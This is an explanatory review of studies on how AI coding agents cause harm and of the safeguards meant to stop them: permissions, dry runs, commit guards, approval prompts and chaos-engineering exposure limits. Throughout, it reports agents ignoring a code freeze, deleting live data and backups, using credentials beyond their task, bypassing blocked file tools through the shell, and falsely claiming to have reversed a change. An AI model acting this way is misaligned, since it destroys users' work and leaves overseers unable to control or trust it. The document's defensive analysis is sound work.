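In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) started with 16,586 public bug reports and requests from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on each one, narrowing the pool to 789 candidates. The lead author and two annotators read those and confirmed 547 safety failures, defined as unintended harm during ordinary, well-intentioned use.

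The failures fell into 33 types, and one incident could belong to several. The three most common were breaking an explicit constraint, destroying data or code without authorisation, and getting around access controls. Destructive operations appeared in 134 incidents and authorisation bypasses in 100. In 86 incidents, the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. In one case, a developer told an agent to add code to a live web service without modifying what was there. The agent changed a configuration file, the system failed to start, and the agent then falsely reported that it had reversed the change.

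The annotators rated 326 of the 547 failures, or 60%, high or critical in severity. They recorded data loss in 170 and some system degradation in 411. These figures cover much more than outages. One of the critical cases was an oversized cloud database that ran up a $2,400 bill over six months, and the collection also includes insecure code that worked normally.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied only agents' use of files on the user's own machine. They gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 of them from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. They excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

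Of the 290 reports, 158 described harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. Among the 207 reports of harm or attacks, 42% involved harm outside the folder where the user had set the agent to work: 15% involved system files, 14% the user's other files, and 13% passwords and similar secrets. These percentages include the demonstrated attacks, so they don't measure accidents alone.

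Some accidents were very simple. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because an unquoted tilde stands for that directory on many systems. In 68% of the cases where the report showed what the agent did afterwards, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 40% of the cases where the report showed whether recovery was possible, some data was permanently lost or there was another effect that nobody could reverse.

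Zhong and colleagues assigned causes to the model, the user, and the software that runs the model's commands, and a report could have more than one cause. The model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports and the software in 218. In 77 reports, the software restricted its own tools for reading and writing files but not shell commands, which can run any program. If the software blocked an agent from deleting a file with those tools, the agent could still delete it from the shell.

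### Why the reports give no failure rate

The 547 failures make up 3.3% of the 16,586 issues, but this percentage doesn't measure how often coding agents fail, because people file issues to report problems or request features, not to record each task that goes well. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need the number of tasks that agents attempted and the number that went wrong. The companies that run the agents may have records of the attempts, but many failures are never reported publicly.

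Comparisons between products have the same weakness. The collection by Zhong and colleagues has 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. If people had used Claude Code for four times as many tasks and reported the same share of failures, Claude Code would have the lower failure rate. The counts also depend on where each product's users complain.

People are more likely to publicly report a wiped disk than a misplaced file, which probably inflates the share of severe cases. Unnoticed harm is rarely reported. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, but that may only mean people report what they notice. Anthropic could calculate a rate for its security-test incidents because it also had records of the uneventful runs. Public reports can show that a type of failure occurs, and often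 how it happens.

### Causes that recur

The table shows how far the four incidents share the same causes.

| Cause | Replit | Kiro | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent removed an obstacle | Unclear: the database appeared empty | Reportedly deleted the environment to resolve a problem | Could not delete the duplicates as before, so destroyed everything listed | Deleted a volume over a mismatched credential |
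| Excess credentials | Write access to live data during development | A role broader than intended | Power to delete all the infrastructure | A domain token with authority over the whole account |
| Test and production not kept apart | One database for both | Not known | New site and live platform in one setup | Staging work could reach live data |
| Backups lost with the data | No | Not known | Yes, as far as the owner could see | Yes, as far as the owner could see |
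| Instructions without enforcement | The freeze | Not known | "Only the duplicates" | Rules against destructive commands |

An agent that deletes whatever is blocking it takes the same shortcut as the agent in the earlier example that replaced a database to repair a login. Al Hasan and Biswas found that bug fixing and system setup accounted for more than 65% of the incidents they studied. Both often start with something that doesn't work, but they may also be the jobs people most often give to coding agents.

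In all four incidents, the agent could use credentials that allowed more than its task required. At PocketOS, the agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task, so restricting the credentials an agent receives is not enough if it can find others on the same machine. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage in each incident, especially at Replit, where the agent did not need to write to live data during development.

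When test and live systems share a database, a setup or a credential, an agent can mistake one for the other, and the software will still carry out the command. At DataTalks.Club, a separate cloud account for the new site would have kept the mistake from affecting the course platform. Grigorev wrote afterwards that he was considering separate development and production accounts for the new site before its launch.

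DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both lost their backups along with their data. Both recovered everything because the hosting company held a copy that the owner could not see. Neither had planned on that copy, and neither would have needed it with an independent backup.

Written instructions failed in several ways. Lemkin's freeze was clear, and the agent ignored it. At PocketOS, the rule that the agent later quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent deleted a volume through a hosting company's API, which the rule didn't cover. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which the model didn't follow an instruction. In 28 of them, the software had shortened a long session and removed the instruction from the text the model was working from, so a more obedient model would not have helped. A check outside the model, such as a required approval,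 doesn't depend on that text.

The PocketOS deletion happened nine months and several model releases after the one at Replit, so better models had not eliminated this kind of accident by April 2026. Both studies appeared in the autumn of 2026, but the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected end in March, so those reports can't show whether models released since then delete live data less often.

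## Deciding before an action: permissions, previews and approval

Suppose the login service of a booking website keeps running out of memory, and an agent investigating the fault proposes to restart it. Before the restart happens, the owner can deny the agent permission to restart anything, use a preview or simulation to check which other services the restart would disrupt, and require a person to approve the command.

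### What the credentials allow

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs. For an agent, this usually means read-only access until it has something to propose. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends giving the agent separate identities for reading and writing. The agent can use the reading identity to see the login service's logs, configuration and health measurements. To restart the service, it submits a request that names the service, the operation and the expected effect. If a person or an automated policy approves, the agent gets a credential that works only for that operation and expires after the call. An agent working in staging should also hold credentials that production rejects.

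Read access can be much broader than write access. Jarmak cites a deployment in which agents made decisions without seeing enough of the system. But anything an agent can read may end up in its output, so customer records and passwords need protection even from a read-only agent.

*AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a strict version of this arrangement, developed at the Walt Disney Company. Its agents read production data from two streaming platforms to find out why users get poor recommendations. They can edit code only in an isolated copy, and a named engineer has to promote any change. This suits recommendations, where a fix can wait another week, but it would be a slow way to repair a login service that is down.

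An agent's list of tools may not show everything it can do. According to Jarmak, an agent that can't delete a backup directly might still take on an administrator's role, edit an access policy or find a stored token, as the PocketOS agent did. The owner therefore has to trace every credential and service the agent can reach, then test the limits. The tests should confirm that the read-only identity can't restart the service and that the temporary one can restart it but not delete it.

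Deletion protection is a setting that makes a provider refuse to delete a database until someone turns the setting off. It helps even when the agent's credential is too broad, provided the agent can't turn it off. People also turn it off themselves. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, a user disabled delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

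Owners can also restrict the form of a command. Many coding tools search an agent's commands for dangerous words, but an agent can delete a file with `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which such a filter failed because it checked a command's text, not its effect. A typed action avoids this problem because the agent can only choose an operation from a fixed list and fill in its target, for example "restart" and "login service".

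*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of limiting a language model to a list of allowed actions while it repaired faults in a test application. When the model could run any command, 25.6% of the services that had been healthy got worse. When it had to choose from five typed actions, only 14.2% did, and the share of faults it repaired rose from 64% to 78%.

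### Limits in the prompt and limits in the system

An owner could write "do not restart services without approval" in the agent's instructions, or issue a credential that can't restart services. The instruction only makes a restart less likely, because it is just one part of the model's input. Replit's code freeze was this kind of instruction. With the restricted credential, the model may still propose a restart, but the server will refuse it.

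In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) compared limits stated in a prompt with limits enforced by a program, using 200 tasks designed to tempt a model into using a forbidden tool. In one task, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to issue a refund. With no limit, the three models tested chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. With a prompt that listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others, the rates were 4.0%, 11.5% and 37.0%, depending on the model. When a program between the model and its tools hid the forbidden ones, the model could not choose them, so the rate was zero.

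These percentages probably overstate the problem, because the experiment forced the models to pick a tool every time. Uppala also gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy and let them decline. When only the prompt limited which tools they could use, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99% of cases, compared with 13% and 35% for the two smaller models. All three are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the exact rates matter less than the fact that an owner couldn't have predicted them.

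Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, found that however a written prohibition was worded, it mainly stopped requests phrased in the same terms, while a check run when a change was being written stopped every forbidden change.

Enforcing a policy outside the model can reduce how much useful work an agent does. In a test of deliberate attacks on agents, *AIRGuard* (2026) reports that putting a policy in the prompt reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 22% to 17% and left the agents' useful work unchanged. Enforcing the policy outside the model reduced that share to 4%, but the score for useful work fell from 86% to 75%.

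A permission system will also enforce a bad rule. According to Amazon, Kiro had a role with broader permissions than its engineer expected, and the cloud platform applied that role as written. Instructions to the agent are still useful because they reduce the number of bad proposals that the other checks have to catch.

### What a dry run shows

If the agent has permission to act, the next check is a dry run, which in Terraform is the `plan` command. According to HashiCorp's documentation, *terraform plan command*, it reads the current state of the real infrastructure, compares it with the written description, and lists the changes that would make them match. In destroy mode, it lists everything that `terraform destroy` would remove. At DataTalks.Club, such a list would have included the live course database, which the agent didn't mention in its message.

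A dry run can be wrong if it lacks information about the live system. Terraform has an option to skip reading the real infrastructure, which makes planning faster, but HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or wrong. Early dry runs in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services on a group of machines, took place on the engineer's own computer. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that these dry runs missed checks that only the server makes, as well as values that the server fills in or changes. To fix this, Kubernetes added a dry run on the server, which puts the request through those checks without saving the result.

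Even the server's dry run doesn't start the program. According to the documentation for Knative, a tool for running services on Kubernetes, the dry run contacts no outside systems and doesn't test whether the new version becomes ready for traffic. If the agent proposes a new version of the login service that crashes on startup, that version can still pass the dry run. A restart has even less to preview because it leaves the configuration unchanged. The harm comes from what other services do while the login service is down.

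Some previews have side effects of their own. *KEP-576*, the design document for Kubernetes' dry-run feature, lists built-in checks that can change the system when a request triggers them, including one that enforces resource quotas. Under this design, the server also rejects a dry run if the request would trigger an external check that doesn't support dry runs.

Previews can also list updates that never happen. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes this happening in Terraform because certain values are unknown until it has made other changes. A reviewer who keeps seeing false entries may start skimming the list.

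Zhong and colleagues propose letting the command run but holding back its results. Their filesystem, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes in a separate layer, so the agent sees its edits while the real files stay as they were. The user then reviews a list of what changed and decides whether to commit it. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it. YoloFS holds back only changes to files, so it could not have held back the PocketOS deletion, which took place on the hosting company's servers.

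### Plans that go stale

A correct preview can become wrong before anyone acts on it. Suppose the agent finds the login service down and proposes a restart, which an engineer approves ten minutes later. If a colleague has repaired the service in the meantime, the restart will interrupt users who have just got back in. HashiCorp warns that other changes can alter a plan's final effect and advises checking the final plan again before applying it.

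Terraform uses a serial number to detect stale plans. The number goes up each time Terraform saves a new record of the infrastructure, and a saved plan includes the number of the record it was based on. According to a reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform refuses to apply the plan unless that number matches the current record's. The drawback is that Terraform can reject a plan even when the contents of the record haven't changed, as happened to the user who started the thread after another process had run.

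In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied how often such checks block harmless work. They tested several "commit guards", which are checks made at the moment of writing, on 16 infrastructure operations, including restarting a failed job and deleting an unused file. In each trial, something could change after the agent read the system and before it acted. Some changes, such as a withdrawn approval, made the action unsafe, while others, such as a new entry in an audit field, did not affect it.

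| Guard | When it blocks the action | Unsafe actions it let through | Harmless changes that made it block | Trials that ended safely with the job done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | Anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version | The record the agent read has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate | A listed safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

For the restart, a predicate guard would check that the login service is still down, and it has to do this as part of the write. When Zheng and colleagues made the check and the write separate steps and forced a change between them, the check was no better than having none.

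The predicate guard's good results depend on a complete list of conditions. The researchers tested five hazards that their lists left out, and the predicate guard let all five through every time. The epoch and version guards stopped three. The other two got past every guard because the change was in a different table. In one case, another job began using a file just before the agent deleted it.

For rare and destructive operations, an owner should probably combine the version and predicate guards, because a needless block delays the work by only a few minutes. A predicate guard alone makes more sense for frequent, mild operations on busy systems, where a version guard would repeatedly block safe work.

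When the guard used the version number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, because a model sometimes wrote a number it hadn't seen and the record's version happened to reach that number. No unsafe change got through when the software kept its own note of the version it had shown the model.

An agent is less likely to retry a blocked action if it is told why the action was blocked. When the researchers told models only that the version had changed, and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models attempted the same unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases. When the researchers instead told them which condition had failed and gave its current value, the rate was 1.6%. The guard remained in place with both messages.

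These figures come from a simulator, one local database and small open models. The researchers also chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so readers can use the table to compare the guards but not to estimate how often plans go stale in real systems.

### Estimating the damage: GuardedAct

Cai and colleagues built GuardedAct to estimate an action's blast radius before running it. A language model reads a diagnosis of the fault and proposes several actions from the typed list: restart a service, drain it (move its work elsewhere), shift traffic, limit the rate of requests, or roll back a configuration. GuardedAct tries each action in a simplified copy of the system, where stand-ins for the real services replay the last five minutes of measurements. It then simulates the next 60 seconds. A service counts as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its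 error rate has risen by more than five percentage points.

The blast radius of an action *a* is

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s|a)

where the sum covers the services within three links of the target in the map of which service depends on which. The weight w(s) is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s|a) is the estimated probability that the action degrades it. GuardedAct uses the fraction of the simulated minute that the service spends degraded as this probability.

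Suppose restarting the login service would degrade the booking service (weight 0.8) for 30 of the 60 seconds and the payment service (weight 0.2) for 15. The blast radius is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45.

GuardedAct then combines the blast radius with a reversibility score, r, which measures how easily someone could undo that type of action. The result is the rollback confidence:

RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

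Bmax is the largest blast radius among the candidates for the current incident. GuardedAct runs the action automatically if RC is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a person. Operators can change the threshold.

A restart has an r of 0.10. If the worst candidate in the incident has a blast radius of 1.5, B/Bmax for the login restart is 0.3 and RC is 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73, so the restart runs. If the worst candidate has a blast radius of 0.9, the ratio is 0.5, RC is 0.55, and the restart goes to a person. The restart and its estimated damage are the same in both cases, but the decision changes because the model proposed a different alternative.

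Another flaw in the formula is that RC can't fall below r, because B/Bmax can't exceed 1. The table gives the highest ratio at which each type of action still runs automatically.

| Action | Reversibility score r | Runs automatically while B/Bmax is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Drain | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Traffic shift | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Rate limit | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | Any value |

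Under this rule, a configuration rollback always runs, however many services it would degrade. Google's engineers gave rolling a program back to an earlier version as an example of an action that is usually safe but sometimes isn't, and the rule cannot catch the exceptions. The opposite error happens when the model proposes only one action. That action is automatically the worst candidate, so its RC equals r, and even a restart that would harm almost nothing has to wait for a person to approve it.

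A fixed ceiling on B would stop the dangerous rollbacks, and measuring B against past incidents would keep the other candidates from affecting the result. GuardedAct already labels each action low, medium or high risk by comparing it with 50 past incidents, but the formula for automatic execution doesn't use the label.

In the experiment, GuardedAct reduced collateral damage to 5.2%, compared with 25.6% for the unrestricted model. It repaired 87.4% of the faults and sent 35% of actions to a person. The typed list alone lowered the damage to 14.2%, which accounts for more than half of the reduction. The simulation and the gate account for the other nine percentage points and add about eight seconds to each action.

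These results come from 500 trials on one benchmark, a model social network with five types of fault. The simulation assumes a complete map of dependencies, which fast-changing systems often lack. If the diagnosis is wrong about which service is at fault, a useless restart can appear safe and go ahead. B also counts only slow responses and errors, so it wouldn't include lost data if someone added deletion to the list of actions.

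Setting the threshold means trading one kind of harm against another. When Cai and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.9, the rate of harm fell from 12% to under 2%, but the repair rate also fell, from 94% to 65%, and the share of actions sent to a person rose from 5% to 80%.

### What the reviewer has to see

Sending an action to a person for approval helps only if that person can judge it. A prompt that only asks "Allow the agent to continue?" gives the reviewer nothing to assess. Jarmak lists what a reviewer needs, including the proposed action, its target and parameters, the evidence behind it and its expected side effects. In a request to approve the login restart, the agent might report that memory has been full since 14:10, that the service was still failing at the last check, and that bookings will probably slow down for half a minute.

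When asking for approval, coding agents often show only the command. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, approving a request to run `python3 setup.py` allows any code in that file to run, even though the command looks routine.

The approval also has to control whether the action runs. Jarmak audited an approval queue she had built for her own agents and found scripts that continued when a required component was missing, so an action could run without a decision. An approval can become outdated, as a plan can, so a commit guard is still useful after a person approves the action.

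### Approval by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people notice harmful commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

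A classifier model, which checks each command before it runs, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. These results suggest that a person who clicks through every prompt adds almost nothing to a good automated check.

The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to production. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and an engineer who gets one request during an outage will probably read it more carefully. Anthropic also sells the classifier as part of its product, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

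*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in ordinary work. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell.

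Habit is one explanation, but the agents may also have improved during those seven months, which would have made it reasonable to approve more of their work. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not separate the two explanations. Their data also come from proposed code, which is usually tested before it reaches users, whereas a command on a live system takes effect immediately.

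People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of this difference must arise because plans are matters of taste, but the difference still supports Jarmak's advice to ask for approval of a meaningful operation, such as deploying one version of one service, rather than every command within it. She would still require separate approval for deletions and for changes to credentials or access policies.

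*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. They appear to be replacing approval in advance with supervision. That can work for a long coding session, but it's a poor safeguard against a deletion that takes nine seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt.

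### The cost of waiting

The case for letting agents act without approval is strongest during an outage, because the damage continues while everyone waits for a reviewer. If every request is failing and it takes 15 minutes to wake an engineer and explain the problem, a service with a 99.9% availability target uses up a third of its monthly error budget before the repair begins. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median wait for a code review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, though such reviews are rarely urgent.

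The usual reply is that a bad repair can do far more harm than the delay. Whether approval is worth the wait depends on the action. Suppose the memory fault affects 5% of logins, so a 15-minute wait does as much harm as 0.75 minutes of complete outage. If the restart has a 2% chance of taking the whole site down for an hour, it causes an average of 1.2 minutes of outage. Waiting is then worthwhile if the reviewer catches every bad restart, but a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of them prevents an average of about 0.16 minutes of outage, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

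Now suppose the agent proposes to delete and rebuild the login database. The chance of a mistake is still 2%, but a mistake would cause a three-day outage. The expected outage is therefore about 86 minutes. Even the inattentive reviewer would reduce that by almost 12 minutes, so the agent should wait for review.

Owners can make many of these decisions before an incident. Jarmak's policy approves service restarts in advance and requires confirmation for every deletion. She recommends expanding an agent's authority one type of action at a time, since hundreds of successful restarts are not evidence that it can safely replace a credential.

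A high approval rate may not show that an agent is ready to act alone. Jarmak cites a practitioner's proposal to let an agent do so once people approve about 95% of its requests unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports the number. Claude Code's users already approve 97% of prompts, so an agent could pass that test because its reviewers had stopped reading. Habitual approval is much less likely to inflate a record of what happened after each action, including failed repairs and later reversals.

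## Limiting exposure and stopping early: the practice of chaos engineering

Permissions, previews and reviewers let some bad actions through. Chaos engineers, who break live systems on purpose to find their weaknesses, have years of practice limiting how many users a harmful action reaches and how long it lasts.

### Why engineers break working systems

Netflix began chaos engineering with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers in the company's live video service. It runs only during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that Netflix's engineers came to design every service to survive the loss of a server.

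Chaos engineers experiment on the live system because a test copy isn't an adequate substitute. Netflix consists of hundreds of programs on thousands of machines, and Basiri and colleagues say the company can't reproduce all of this for a test. Even a complete copy would have different traffic and settings. The code that most needs testing also runs least often. Many programs have a fallback, a substitute response for when another program fails. For example, if the service that picks personal recommendations is down, Netflix can show everyone the same popular titles. Engineers mostly test the normal path, so a broken fallback can go unnoticed until it is needed.

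A fallback can also make a failure worse. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) describes a service A that normally calls B, which calls C. C becomes overloaded and returns errors to B. B's fallback is broken, so B returns errors to A, which falls back to calling C directly. This gives C more work when it is already overloaded. The teams behind A, B and C could each test their own service thoroughly and still miss this problem.

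*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on chaos engineering, found several authors who considered experiments in production too risky and did not treat them as essential to the method. The review favors production if engineers can control the fault. A 2017 O'Reilly book by Netflix engineers adds the condition that engineers should already expect the system to survive. If they know it will break, they should fix it first.

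### The form of an experiment

An experiment needs a steady-state metric, a measure of normal service that engineers watch while the fault is present. Netflix counts how many viewers start a video each second. The count follows a predictable curve over the day, so an unexpected dip means something is wrong. An online shop might count completed purchases. Both are better measures than processor load, which can rise without affecting any user.

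Engineers hypothesize that the metric will stay the same for users who get the fault and users who don't. They introduce the fault for a small group and look for a difference. Before starting, they also decide what would make them abort the experiment. The O'Reilly book gives the example of stopping when 5% or more of requests fail to return a response to customers' devices. It describes a "big red button" on a screen for stopping an experiment by hand, but recommends an automatic stop as well.

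If the system survives, the engineers widen the experiment in stages:

1. They introduce the fault on a few devices.
2. They apply it to a small percentage of traffic, spread across all the servers. This tests whether a single request can survive the fault.
3. They send a small percentage of users to a few particular servers and concentrate the fault there. This can reveal problems that appear only when many calls fail together, such as a server running out of memory.
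4. They apply it to everyone.

A service may cope when a few of its calls time out but collapse when most do, so it can pass the second stage and still fail the third. A collapse in the third stage should affect only the users on those servers.

### How ChAP runs an experiment

Netflix automated the third stage with the Chaos Automation Platform, or ChAP. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) explains ChAP with an experiment on bookmarks, the service that records where a viewer stopped watching. If bookmarks fails, viewers should still be able to watch videos from the beginning.

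1. An engineer chooses the fault (calls to bookmarks fail) and the service to observe. Here that is a service called API, which makes those calls.
2. ChAP creates two small copies of the API servers, called the baseline and the canary. If API has 180 servers and the experiment covers 1% of users, each copy has two. Both run the same software with the same settings as the original.
3. ChAP starts a job that counts successful and failed video starts and downloads in each group and reports every second. Netflix's main monitoring system is too slow for this, because its most recent reliable data are typically five minutes old.
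4. The program that receives all requests from viewers' devices randomly assigns 1% of users to the baseline and another 1% to the canary. It sends each user's requests to the matching servers. It also adds a label to the canary users' requests, and any program that would call bookmarks for them returns an error instead.
5. ChAP compares the groups while the experiment runs and stops early if the canary users are having too much trouble.
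6. At the end, ChAP withdraws the labels and the special routing, deletes both copies, and runs a fuller statistical comparison.

ChAP compares the canary with a separate baseline, rather than with the other 98% of users, because the canary servers have just started and haven't yet built up the stored answers that make older servers fast. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, guidance for the deployment tool that ChAP uses, therefore recommends a baseline of the same size and age with the same kind of traffic. Any remaining difference should then come from the change.

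ChAP runs experiments only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. All the experiments running at once can affect at most 5% of traffic in any of Netflix's three regions. None can run while engineers are moving traffic out of a troubled region, because ChAP's traffic estimates would then be wrong.

A companion program, Monocle, designs experiments automatically. It skips a service if the service has no fallback, if its failure is known to hurt users, or if Monocle's information about it is out of date. Monocle doesn't repeat a failed experiment until a person has looked at the result.

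ChAP and Monocle found real weaknesses. In one experiment, they delayed a call by about 900 milliseconds, and all the threads that handle such calls became stuck waiting. Netflix's default is ten threads, which can handle only about 11 calls a second when each call takes 0.9 seconds, so the program started refusing the rest. The solution was to give up on slow calls sooner.

One experiment showed that Netflix could tolerate errors from a certain service. Later, the service's servers all vanished from the directory that other programs use to find them, and this caused an incident. The experiment had missed this weakness because ChAP simulated only an error response. Basiri and colleagues conclude that automated experiments can be safe. Their conclusion is credible as the judgment of the people who ran the system, but they don't report how many experiments ran, how often ChAP stopped one or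 how many viewers lost service, so readers can't calculate a rate of harm.

### Noisy errors and thresholds

Basiri and colleagues found that error counts can be a misleading measure of harm because a single faulty device can raise the count by failing repeatedly. Suppose a group sends 100 requests a second and 0.1% of them normally fail, which is six failures a minute. One television that retries a failing request every second adds another 60. If that television happens to be in the canary group, the experiment appears to have caused serious harm.

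The engineers had to substantially raise the error threshold for stopping. This prevents false alarms but allows more real harm before the stop. Counting affected users instead of errors would reduce the problem, because the television would then count only once.

Counts of successful starts are steadier, but they can hide a fault that affects few people. If one rare brand of television can't play anything, the total barely changes. Netflix could include more of those televisions in each experiment, but that would expose a larger share of their owners, which the engineers were reluctant to do.

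In *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix*, Hochstein reports that the length of the experiment, the amount of traffic and the stop thresholds needed a lot of tuning. According to his slides, there must be enough traffic for engineers to tell whether there is a weakness, but too much injected failure causes customers unnecessary pain.

### Stop conditions in AWS Fault Injection Service

AWS sells a similar tool, Fault Injection Service (FIS), to its cloud customers. It tells them to define the steady state first, then set an alarm for when performance is no longer acceptable. The customer names that alarm as a stop condition, and FIS stops the experiment if the alarm goes off. Customers can't resume a stopped experiment and have to start a new one. *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a literature review, lists this kind of abort monitor among the key components of chaos-engineering platforms.

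A customer can also set the stop condition to "none", and one of AWS's published examples does so. That may be acceptable for a test on an idle system, but on a live one it leaves only the planned duration and someone watching the test to limit the damage.

In September 2024, AWS (2024) added a safety lever that stops every experiment an account is running in a region and blocks new ones. Customers can use it before a big sale, or have an alarm trigger it. Some experiments may still be running while the lever is in an intermediate state that AWS calls "engaging".

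### What small exposure and fast stopping are worth

The number of requests that fail because of a bad action is roughly

failures = R × e × f × T

where R is the number of requests a second, e is the share exposed to the action, f is the share of exposed requests that fail because of it, and T is the time needed to detect the problem and stop.

If a service handles 10,000 requests a second and an action affects 1% of them, it affects 100 requests a second. If half of those fail and it takes 70 seconds to detect the problem and stop the action, 100 × 0.5 × 70 = 3,500 requests fail. If the same action affected all requests, 350,000 would fail.

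With a 99.9% target over 30 days, this service has an error budget of 25.92 million failed requests. The table also includes a 30-minute response, which is plausible if stopping depends on someone noticing the problem on a graph.

| Share exposed | Time to detect and stop | Failed requests | Share of the 30-day error budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 seconds | 3,500 | 0.014% |
| 100% | 70 seconds | 350,000 | 1.4% |
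| 1% | 30 minutes | 90,000 | 0.35% |
| 100% | 30 minutes | 9,000,000 | 35% |

The service could tolerate about 7,400 mistakes of the first kind in a month but fewer than three of the last kind. Small exposure also compensates for slow detection. A mistake that reaches 1% of users for half an hour does about a quarter of the harm of one that reaches everyone for 70 seconds.

These savings depend on measuring the exposed group separately. In the first case, the failure rate across the whole service rises by only 0.5 percentage points. Even if every exposed request failed, the rate would rise by one point, so an alarm set at 5% of all requests would never go off. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to trying out new software on a small share of traffic, gives a similar example in which a release that breaks 20% of requests and reaches 5% of traffic produces an overall error rate of 1%, which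 engineers may mistake for ordinary noise.

### Why a smaller group takes longer to judge

A fault that breaks half of all requests is obvious after about ten, so almost all of the 70 seconds in the example is spent waiting for measurements to arrive and the stop to take effect. Mild faults are much harder to detect because their effects are difficult to distinguish from random variation.

Suppose 0.1% of requests normally fail and an action doubles that to 0.2%. To make the difference three times as large as its typical random variation (its standard error), the canary and the baseline each need n requests, where

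n = 3² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / 0.001² ≈ 27,000

At 1% exposure, the canary receives that many in four and a half minutes. At 0.1%, it takes 45 minutes. The number of failures then has two parts:

failures = R × e × f × T + f × n

The first part comes from the fixed delay and shrinks as exposure is reduced. The second comes from the requests needed to recognise the fault and stays the same however small the group is. The next table compares the mild fault with the severe one, with the delay still at 70 seconds.

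| Share exposed | Time until the mild fault is stopped | Failures from the mild fault | Failures from the severe fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46 minutes | 28 | 350 |
| 1% | 5.7 minutes | 34 | 3,500 |
| 10% | 1.6 minutes | 97 | 35,000 |

Cutting exposure from 1% to 0.1% prevents 3,150 failures for the severe fault but only about six for the mild one, and it makes the mild fault's test take eight times as long. This is a good argument for widening exposure in stages, because a very small first stage catches severe faults with few failures, and later stages have enough traffic to catch mild ones. The calculation assumes that requests fail independently, so it would not hold for the television that keeps retrying.

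Checking results frequently also increases the risk of a false alarm. If a test gives a false alarm 1% of the time and someone runs it on fresh data every minute for half an hour, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that Netflix's developers repeatedly ran tests that they should have used only once, and that false alarms led them to look for faults that didn't exist.

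Their solution is a sequential test, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often someone checks the results. For each group, it estimates the full distribution of a measurement, such as how long videos take to start, with a margin of error. The test stops once there is a point in the distribution where the two groups' margins don't overlap. It can therefore detect a change that makes the slowest starts much slower without changing the average.

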